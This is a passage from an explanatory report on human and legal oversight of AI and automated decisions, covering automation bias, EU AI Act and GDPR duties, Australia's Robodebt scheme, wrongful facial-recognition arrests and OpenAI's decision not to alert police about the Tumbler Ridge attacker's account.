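The most convincing position lies between Green and the rules he criticised. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine pointed out that oversight sometimes works, for example when child welfare staff corrected wrong algorithmic advice, but often fails. In their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. They concluded that the EU should require tests of human oversight. Their proposal keeps Green's demand for evidence, which would make sense even if he read the research too pessimistically.

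### What Article 14 asks for, and what a signature proves

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main rule on the subject, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and apparently the first to appear in any EU law.

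They doubt that the duty falls on the right party. The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, while Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign people with the necessary skills. But automation bias also depends on motivation and on how an organisation arranges the work, which the provider doesn't control. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a bank from doubling each analyst's caseload.

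Awareness of an AI's flaws may not help much anyway. The recruiters and bankers knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still did significantly worse than those who received suggestions without them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the course clearly didn't fully protect the physicians from the errors.

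The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, an authority would need to know the right decision, which Laux and Ruschemeier note is difficult or impossible in many cases. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give providers more specific guidance.

An institution is likely to offer the reviewer's signature as proof of oversight. A signature shows who approved a decision and when, but not whether she read the file for 15 minutes or clicked through in three seconds. Suppose the bank's 20 reviewers, who can handle 560 payments a day at 15 minutes each, receive 1,120. They can sign them all by spending half as long on each, and the bank's records will appear to show twice as much oversight.

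Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this sort of arrangement "fictional human oversight". The reviewer exists but cannot in practice judge independently, perhaps because she has no time, no access to the evidence or no authority to say no. A better record would include which documents she opened, how long she spent and her reasons in her own words, though even that would show only that she had the chance to find a mistake.

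### Which remedies have been tested

Reviewers can be asked to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, so that they compare the two answers instead of just adopting the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that earlier studies found this reduces over-reliance, but newer evidence is less encouraging. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, yet in the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician switched to the AI's answer 17 times.

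*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians do better seeing the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. It involved 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Scores were 85% for clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first and 82% for those who gave their own first. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

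This is less surprising than it sounds, because the AI alone averaged 87%. Anything that makes people rely less on an adviser who is usually right will make them reject some good advice. A bank wants to know whether recording a judgment first helps when the AI is wrong, and average scores can't show that. Recording it also lets the bank see when an analyst changed her mind and check afterwards whether she was right to.

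**A second independent reader.** The closest test used language models as the second reader. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. To set expectations, they told the treatment group how accurate ChatGPT is on a benchmark. They also showed this group a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group received both aids together, the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light. None of these trials added a second human reader, which is what most institutions would mean by "a second independent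 reader".

An institution also has to keep the second reader independent of the first. Everett and colleagues measured how often the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the clinician's initial ones. This happened in 3% of sampled cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when the prompt already included the clinician's answer, even though the instructions called for an independent analysis. If the second reader, whether a person or software, sees the first one's conclusion, their agreement may therefore mean very little.

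**Minimum review time.** Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, but did not test it. In the pathology experiment, experts gave up a correct judgment about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This suggests that more time might limit the damage without catching more mistakes. A timer that disables the approve button for two minutes is an even weaker safeguard, since an analyst can spend those minutes on something else.

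Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on performance from adding explanations or confidence levels, though many vendors offer explanations as the solution. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can even increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. For example, a fraud alert that links to the customer's change of address is probably easy to check, while one that lists numerical weights probably isn't.

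**Planted test cases.** Kasneci and Kasneci also propose mixing known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and measuring how many they find. This is a well-established way to measure error detection, because the trials with deliberately wrong suggestions used the same method. Those trials did not examine whether planted cases also make reviewers more careful.

### How to read an override rate

Institutions that monitor their reviewers at all tend to look at the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes. It depends on three things. If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors, and she wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs, then

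*override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f*

A rate near zero can therefore come from a small *e* or a small *d*, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the two. A high rate isn't reassuring either, since the recruiters and bankers often overruled their AI and still failed to stop the discrimination.

In an invented example, two banks each review 1,000 freezes and override 2% of them. Each bank then takes 50 old freezes that it now knows were wrong and hides them among the current ones.

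| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong freezes among the 1,000 (unknown to the bank) | 20 | 180 |
| Wrong freezes the reviewers lift | 18 | 18 |
| Correct freezes the reviewers lift by mistake | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong freezes left in place | 2 | 162 |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Estimated wrong freezes | 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 | 18 ÷ 0.1 = 180 |

The planted cases show that Bank A has a good model and attentive reviewers, while Bank B has neither. Each bank can also use them to estimate how often its model is wrong. It rechecks its 20 overrides, finds that 18 were justified, and divides 18 by the share of planted errors its reviewers caught.

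Fifty planted cases are more than enough to tell these two banks apart, but the estimate for Bank B is rough. Its true detection rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%, which would mean between about 85 and 415 wrong freezes. Detecting smaller differences requires much larger tests. To distinguish reviewers who catch 90% of errors from reviewers who catch 80%, a bank would need about 200 planted cases for each group.

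The estimate is also reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The dermatologists resisted 92% of the wrong answers that seemed to have no support, but only 35% of those that seemed well supported. A bank that planted only errors that seemed unsupported would conclude that its reviewers were excellent. A bank should also count how many correct freezes its reviewers lift, because a reviewer who lifts every freeze will catch every planted error. And it has to remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them, or it may freeze a real customer's account as part of a test.

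A bank that can't plant cases could have someone else recheck a random sample of the freezes its reviewers confirmed, without seeing the model's score or the reviewers' decisions. In a sample of 100, a perfect checker would find about 17 wrong freezes at Bank B and most likely none at Bank A. An ordinary checker would find fewer, especially if she worked from the same incomplete file as the reviewers.

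## What can legal review decide, and what happens when its advice is ignored?

Lawyers can miss an AI's mistakes as easily as other reviewers can. But they can also decide whether the law allows what the institution plans to do, which no accuracy test can settle. A bank could break the law by using a fraud model even if the model is right 99% of the time.

### Three jobs that can conflict

Legal review involves three jobs. Before a system goes live, and again whenever it changes, a lawyer judges whether the institution may lawfully use it. When someone escalates a case, the lawyer judges whether that decision may stand, for example whether a bank had grounds to freeze a customer's account. The lawyer also protects the institution when a customer sues or a regulator asks questions.

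Suppose 300 customers complain about accounts frozen by a bank's AI model, and the bank's lawyer settles with each of them confidentially. She has served the bank well in each dispute, but no court has ruled on the model, and the colleague who has to decide whether the bank may keep using it may never hear about the complaints. If one lawyer does both jobs, the problem is worse because she would be defending her own earlier advice. The bank should at least have someone else judge whether that advice was wrong.

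Legal privilege makes the conflict worse. It lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer, made to get legal advice, out of court and often away from regulators. This protection is useful because a manager who expects an opponent to read her email won't ask whether her project is illegal. But privilege also covers the lawyer's answer, so an investigator may be able to see that the bank kept using the model after March, but not that its lawyer advised against it in February.

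Privilege generally protects communications, not the underlying facts, so a bank can't hide its model's error rate by copying a lawyer on emails about it. The client can also waive privilege. As a practical safeguard, an organization can keep a simple log, outside the legal files, of who asked for legal review, when, for which system, and who then decided to go ahead. These entries usually aren't privileged, and an investigator can use them to identify whom to question.

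### When a score counts as the decision

Legal review is more than a formality because the law requires more than a person's signature. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

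Having one company calculate a score and another make the decision does not necessarily avoid Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about someone whose loan application had failed, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders decided. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the words of the order quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The German court had described how an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

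The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't have had one to give, according to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out.

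Under the SCHUFA ruling, a bank's override rate can become legal evidence. If analysts confirm 99% of the freezes that an outside vendor's score recommends, the vendor will struggle to argue that the bank doesn't draw strongly on the score. But the ruling doesn't settle whether Article 22 still applies when analysts review cases carefully and nearly always agree with the score, so a cautious lawyer would want evidence of what they did in each case.

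In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added a duty to explain automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Lawyers who review a contract with an AI vendor should therefore check that the vendor will supply the explanation.

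Legislators, by contrast, have been moving to loosen the rules on automated decisions. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal is in a separate bill from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026, so those amendments did not change Article 22.

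### Duties for whoever uses the system

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the skills and authority to do it, follow the provider's instructions, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that a system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Someone must therefore have the authority to suspend the system, but the Act leaves the deployer to decide who.

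Article 27 requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a system. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms providing public services, and companies that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm and in what way, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then notify a regulator of the results, but they don't need its approval. A lawyer can use the assessment to force the organisation to debate the risks, but a deployer can record a serious risk, accept it, and still have completed the assessment.

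The 2026 Omnibus postponed both duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Until then, an organisation's lawyer can recommend an assessment but can't say that the AI Act requires one. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

American credit law instead requires lenders to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. "Failed to reach a qualifying score" isn't specific enough, and the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. A lender that can't identify which factors led a model to refuse someone can't write a lawful notice, so it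 shouldn't use that model to refuse people.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took this view in a 2022 circular. An agency can withdraw a circular, but the duty to give reasons is in the statute itself. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to narrow discrimination claims under Regulation B would not change that duty. A lawyer can use the notice to test an individual case by asking the loan officer for the reasons and comparing them with what the model used. The notice wouldn't help the customer whose current account the bank froze, because that is not a refusal of credit.

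### When a lawyer must go over a manager's head

The manager who asks for advice may not like the answer. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of professional conduct, which US states adopt in their own versions. Under Model Rule 1.13, a company lawyer's client is the organisation and not the manager she deals with. The rule works in steps:

1. The lawyer knows that someone in the organisation is violating, or intends to violate, a legal duty owed to it, or a law whose violation could be attributed to it.
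2. The violation is likely to injure the organisation substantially.
3. She must then do what is reasonably necessary in the organisation's best interest. Unless she reasonably believes it unnecessary, she takes the matter to a higher authority and, if it is serious enough, to the highest one, usually the board.
4. If the highest authority fails to deal with a clear violation of law, and she reasonably believes that substantial injury to the organisation is reasonably certain, she may disclose as much confidential information as is necessary to prevent it.

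Step 4 doesn't apply to lawyers the organisation has hired to investigate or defend an alleged violation, so they have less freedom to speak. The rule also protects the organisation, not the people it harms, so wrongly frozen accounts matter here only if they could lead to lawsuits, fines or similar damage to the bank. The word "knows" sets a high bar for a lawyer who only suspects that a model is unlawful.

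The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has a stricter rule for lawyers who represent public companies before it, 17 CFR Part 205. A lawyer who has credible evidence of a material violation of securities law, or of a breach of fiduciary duty, must report it to the chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive together. The chief legal officer must inquire and, unless that officer reasonably concludes there is no violation, get the company to respond appropriately. If the lawyer doesn't receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. She can go to the directors first if telling the executives would be futile. She may also tell the SEC in limited circumstances, for example to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial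 financial injury. A junior lawyer can meet her duty by telling her supervising lawyer.

Part 205 could apply if a company told investors that a person checks every AI refusal when nobody does, but it probably wouldn't apply to the wrong refusals themselves. Under both rules, the lawyer can take concerns to the people in charge but has no power to stop the company from acting.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of an institution carrying on despite legal advice. The scheme raised debts automatically using a simple average, not machine learning, but officials acted on its output against hundreds of thousands of people. Government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began.

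From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what they had reported. If someone couldn't explain a gap, the department demanded money back. But under the legislation, benefits depended on the income in each fortnight. Suppose a casual worker is on an employer's books all year but earns her whole A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights. She then claims benefits and correctly reports no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden that much in each fortnight on benefits.

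According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

**The early advice.** The most detailed account of the legal advice is the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, discussed the plan with DHS in October 2014. On 7 November one of its policy officials advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that he couldn't see how anyone could defend the debts in court. On 18 December a DSS lawyer gave the formal legal advice in a single sentence, which said that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". He sent it to the official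 who had asked for it and copied in one other lawyer, but nobody told DHS before Christmas.

DHS had the objection in writing by 20 January 2015. DSS now put it more firmly, stating that averaging "does not accord" with the legislation. DHS's own lawyers had given advice six days earlier, but they answered only the questions put to them, and nobody had asked whether averaging was lawful. Staff in the compliance branch drafted a rebuttal themselves. One of them asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?", and one replied that she didn't think so.

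In February DHS officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that DSS thought the plan needed new legislation. He agreed that the departments should work on it. But later that month Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, told DSS officials that the revised plan would not use averaging, and deleted the reference to it from the Cabinet paper. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had intentionally misled them. The final paper described legislation as unnecessary, and a Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March as one of 51 social services proposals.

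Two inquiries disagree about how the objection disappeared. In 2023 findings that the Federal Court quotes, the Royal Commission blamed Morrison for taking a paper to Cabinet without asking why it reversed the legal position. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he was entitled to rely on his department. It also found that by 25 March at least two DSS officials knew that averaging was still in the plan and had come to accept DHS's view that it was lawful. If that is right, deception explains only part of the failure, because policy officials also dropped a legal objection that no lawyer had withdrawn.

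**The scheme continued for three more years.** By early 2017 it was under heavy public criticism, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. DSS obtained a second legal advice that supported the scheme. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer who gave it had influenced it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

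Six people were referred to the anti-corruption body. It found that two of them, Withnell and Wilson, had acted corruptly, but judged the admissible evidence insufficient to prove an offence against either. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and DHS's chief counsel. The Royal Commission had also accused the chief counsel of holding back advice that she expected executives not to want.

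In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave DSS advice that left little room to defend averaging. DSS paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, according to InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear* (2022). The New Daily (2023) reported that a former chief counsel told the Royal Commission he had assumed the department secretaries knew about the advice. The Royal Commission found the in-house legal teams of both departments "compromised", according to Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023).

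Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, assigns much of the responsibility to senior leaders and to heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts. This account fits 2017 and 2018 better than the start of the scheme, when the doubts did reach DHS and the compliance branch argued them away.

Meanwhile, people were challenging their debts individually. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. A tribunal could cancel an individual debt but could not end the scheme. DSS had foreseen the problem in its 2014 policy advice, which warned that it could not let such debts "reach a tribunal". The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law.

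The government settled a class action in 2021 for about A$112 million. The judge who approved the settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

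In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The judge thought the misfeasance case was stronger for the years from 2017, but he was approving a settlement and did not find any official liable. The new compensation is more than four times the whole first settlement, so the record of who knew what was clearly worth a great deal to the claimants, whatever the reason each document stayed hidden.

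### The missing decision right

The lawyers who doubted Robodebt could give an opinion, but nobody needed their agreement. In an early draft of the Cabinet paper, DHS staff had ticked a box to confirm that someone had assessed the legal risk, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that any DHS lawyer had been consulted. Nobody had the right to refuse legal clearance. Someone independent of both departments should have been able to keep the plan from Cabinet until they were satisfied that it was lawful or a named superior overruled them in writing. That person should also have had the authority to suspend debts based only on averaging once the scheme was running. DHS did pause the scheme in January 2017, but it did so to fix operational problems.

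A duty to report up, like the American ones, would probably have helped only at a late stage. In December 2014 the DSS lawyer had a doubt about a proposal, not knowledge of a violation. By 2018, a lawyer with the Clayton Utz draft would have had good reason to take it to the secretary, but the secretary could still have chosen not to act.

Legal advice that a project "may not" be lawful needn't stop it for good. The advice could trigger a full opinion by a fixed date and put the project on hold until then, which would reduce the risk of cautious lawyers blocking too much. Elected ministers would still decide policy, because if they disliked the opinion they could ask parliament to change the law. DSS had told DHS that such a change was necessary.

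Australia's reforms partly address this problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on the need for legislation and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with it. It also recommended that the two departments finalise draft advice within three months or document why they hadn't. The government reported in February 2026 that it had implemented the budget rules and most of those on legal practice. New directions for government legal work took effect in March, according to Lander & Rogers' *New Commonwealth legal services directions commenced 2 March 2026*.

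These rules make legal advice harder to lose, but ministers can still read a negative opinion and go ahead. The National Anti-Corruption Commission described a stronger safeguard: no such measure could go to the Cabinet committee without an independent written opinion that it complies with the law. The Commission did not formally recommend this because it considered the earlier reforms sufficient. The safeguard would apply to budget proposals, so it would not cover changes an agency makes to an existing system without asking Cabinet for money.

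## Who reviews an AI lead before police act, or before a company calls the police?

A judge who finds the evidence weak can refuse to sign an arrest warrant, a safeguard that Robodebt lacked. But the judge reads only what the detective has written, and the detective may not know how the software arrived at the suspect's name. When an AI company suspects that one of its users is planning violence, no judge is involved, and the company usually decides alone whether to tell the police.

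### From a photo to a warrant

A facial recognition search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera. The software compares that face with a gallery of known people, which may contain police mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures copied from social media. It returns a candidate list ranked by similarity. In a full review process, six people then have a chance to reject the lead.

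| Person | What they see | What they can reject |
|---|---|---|
| First examiner | Probe image and candidate list | A poor image, or every candidate |
| Second examiner | The same, ideally without the first examiner's choice | The proposed match |
| Supervisor | The request and both examiners' findings | A search that breaks policy, or the release of the lead |
| Detective | The lead and the rest of the case file | The lead, if nothing else connects the person to the crime |
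| Prosecutor | The detective's report | The warrant application or the charges |
| Judge | A sworn statement | The warrant |

The first examiner's most valuable power is to reject the whole list, because software that ranks faces by similarity can put someone first even if the culprit isn't in the gallery. Suppose the gallery contains 100 million innocent people, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of looking enough like the culprit to score above the software's threshold. On average, ten of them will appear on the list.

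This makes later visual checks much weaker than they seem. A detective who compares a candidate's driving licence photo with the shop's video will probably see a resemblance, because the software chose her for that resemblance. A witness looking at a line-up has the same problem. Both can still rule somebody out, for example because of a tattoo, but their agreement with the software's match adds little. Phone locations and bank records are better evidence because they don't depend on the face, so they can separate the culprit from lookalikes.

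### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake IDs to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from a fake ID through facial recognition software. The software returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old in Tennessee, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. West Fargo had licensed the software from Clearview AI, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

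US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She was in custody until about 24 December, when prosecutors dropped all eight charges. That is about 163 days, though news reports say nearly six months. By her own count, she spent 108 of those days in a Tennessee jail. Gulf News reports that unrelated probation violations also accounted for part of that time, so the match may not explain all of it. She was released after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

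Accounts of the search differ. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), relying on a local broadcaster, describes a match with a woman in surveillance video. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance photos as well as the ID photo, which probably explains the difference. The mistake matters because the photo on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it. Even if the match had been correct, police would still have had to prove that the person in the photo was the one at the bank.

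A Fargo detective then compared the video with Lipps's social media and driving licence photos. Lipps sued him and the city in September 2026, as Ratanpal (2026) reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. She alleges that he had no independent evidence, that no bank witness had identified her, and that he never checked her financial or travel records. She also says she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage doesn't. The city has declined to comment, and no court has ruled on these claims.

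West Fargo's police reportedly looked at the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. This allegation comes from the complaint, as reported by Fox News and Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, so it needs better confirmation. If it is true, one department rejected the lead and the next used it to seek an arrest. Departments should pass on any rejection along with the lead, so that the next detective at least has to explain why he disagrees.

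The complaint also alleges that Fargo's police presented the match as a positive identification without disclosing that nobody had verified it. A judge who received that application would have had little reason to refuse it. West Fargo and the state already had policies against relying on facial recognition alone, but a judge can't enforce such a policy without knowing what other evidence the detective has.

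Fargo's police also seem not to have decided whether to use the system at all. Zibolski said his department did not use facial recognition and "would not have allowed" it, but West Fargo's police say they have received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use theirs. Fargo's officers could therefore get results from a tool their chief had never approved. Fargo's department has since stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added oversight of facial recognition leads.

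Checking Lipps's bank records before the arrest would have done her almost no harm if the match was wrong. A department could require at least one such check before anyone seeks a warrant in a case that began with a facial recognition lead. It could also require a prosecutor to review the evidence again within days of the arrest, especially when the suspect is in a distant state and may wait months for extradition.

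### The Detroit rules

Detroit's police accepted detailed rules in June 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams. In 2020 they had arrested him at home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A search using a blurry security still had returned his old driving licence photo as its ninth result. A security contractor who had seen the video, but not the theft, then picked him out of six photos.

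Under the settlement, Detroit's police:

- may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one
- may not put someone in a line-up based solely on a facial recognition lead, without independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime
- must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher rate of mistakes with people of colour
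- must audit the cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant

The city also paid Williams $300,000, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The line-up rule is the most important because it stops police from treating one resemblance as two pieces of evidence. New York had no such protection when its police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025. According to a New York Times report that August, a victim had picked him from a photo line-up that followed a facial recognition match, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

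In Fargo the detective compared the photos himself, apparently without a line-up. His comparison shouldn't count as independent evidence either, since it relied on the same face. A police force that copies Detroit's rule could define independent evidence as anything that would point to the suspect even if nobody knew what the culprit looked like. A fingerprint or a phone at the scene would qualify. Living in the same city would too, but it is far too weak to be reliable, so the rule needs to require evidence that is both independent and reliable.

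The settlement binds only Detroit. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests that followed a facial recognition match, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Nobody knows the full number. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Robert Williams, said that police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. Without those notes, a defence lawyer may not know about a search and so can't challenge it.

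### Permission in Europe and Britain

The EU requires outside permission before police use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, lets police do this in public places only to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law that permits it, and police then need authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the data.

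Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a biometric identification from a high-risk system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the ground that the requirement is disproportionate, so the rule could be absent where a mistake is most likely to get someone detained. Under the 2026 Omnibus, the rule applies only from December 2027.

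Neither check would clearly have protected Lipps. Her case involved a stored image rather than a live camera, and for searches of recorded images the Act will require police to seek authorisation within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The West Fargo search would probably have fallen within that exception. A second person might have rejected the match, but might also have seen the same resemblance as the first. The Act also forbids police to rely solely on such a search when making a decision that harms someone, but West Fargo already had a similar policy.

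British police approve their own use of live facial recognition. Under the College of Policing's national guidance, a senior officer, normally a superintendent or above, authorises a deployment, and an officer at the scene decides whether to stop a person the system has flagged. Neither decision needs a judge's approval. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025.

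A superintendent can decide quickly and knows the local threat, but works for the force that wants the deployment. A judge is independent, which makes the European model better for deciding whether to scan thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything. For an individual arrest, Detroit's rules look more useful than either model because they specify what evidence the police must have, whoever approves the arrest. Requiring a judge would not have added a check in Fargo, where one was already involved.

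### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

When an AI company refers a user to the police, the lead comes from the company's software. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. OpenAI staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police.

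On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI publicly confirmed the flag and the ban less than two weeks later (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

At the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only if there was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June.

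That judgement could have been correct about imminence, since the attack came eight months later. But a test for imminent harm has a weakness. It works for someone who says he is leaving the house with a gun, but it will miss a person who returns to the same violent idea for months without naming a date, and the company may not have another chance to notice her. After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account, it could no longer monitor her through it, and OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public.

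About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the account, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder. Press reports differ on who decided against it. The Decoder says management refused, and The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) describes leaders overruling staff. In *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that the dozen staff members debated the question and decided against it themselves. All three rely on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, so they are not independent accounts.

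### The allegation about global affairs

On 2 September 2026, 30 people who had been at the school during the shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their complaints allege that investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team overruled them. Chris Lehane leads that team, which handles public relations and political relationships. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it.

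These remain allegations, and that complaint makes this one "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but doesn't claim to know it first-hand. Lehane is not a defendant. According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigations team and the legal department report to him, and he denied that political or public relations concerns played any part.

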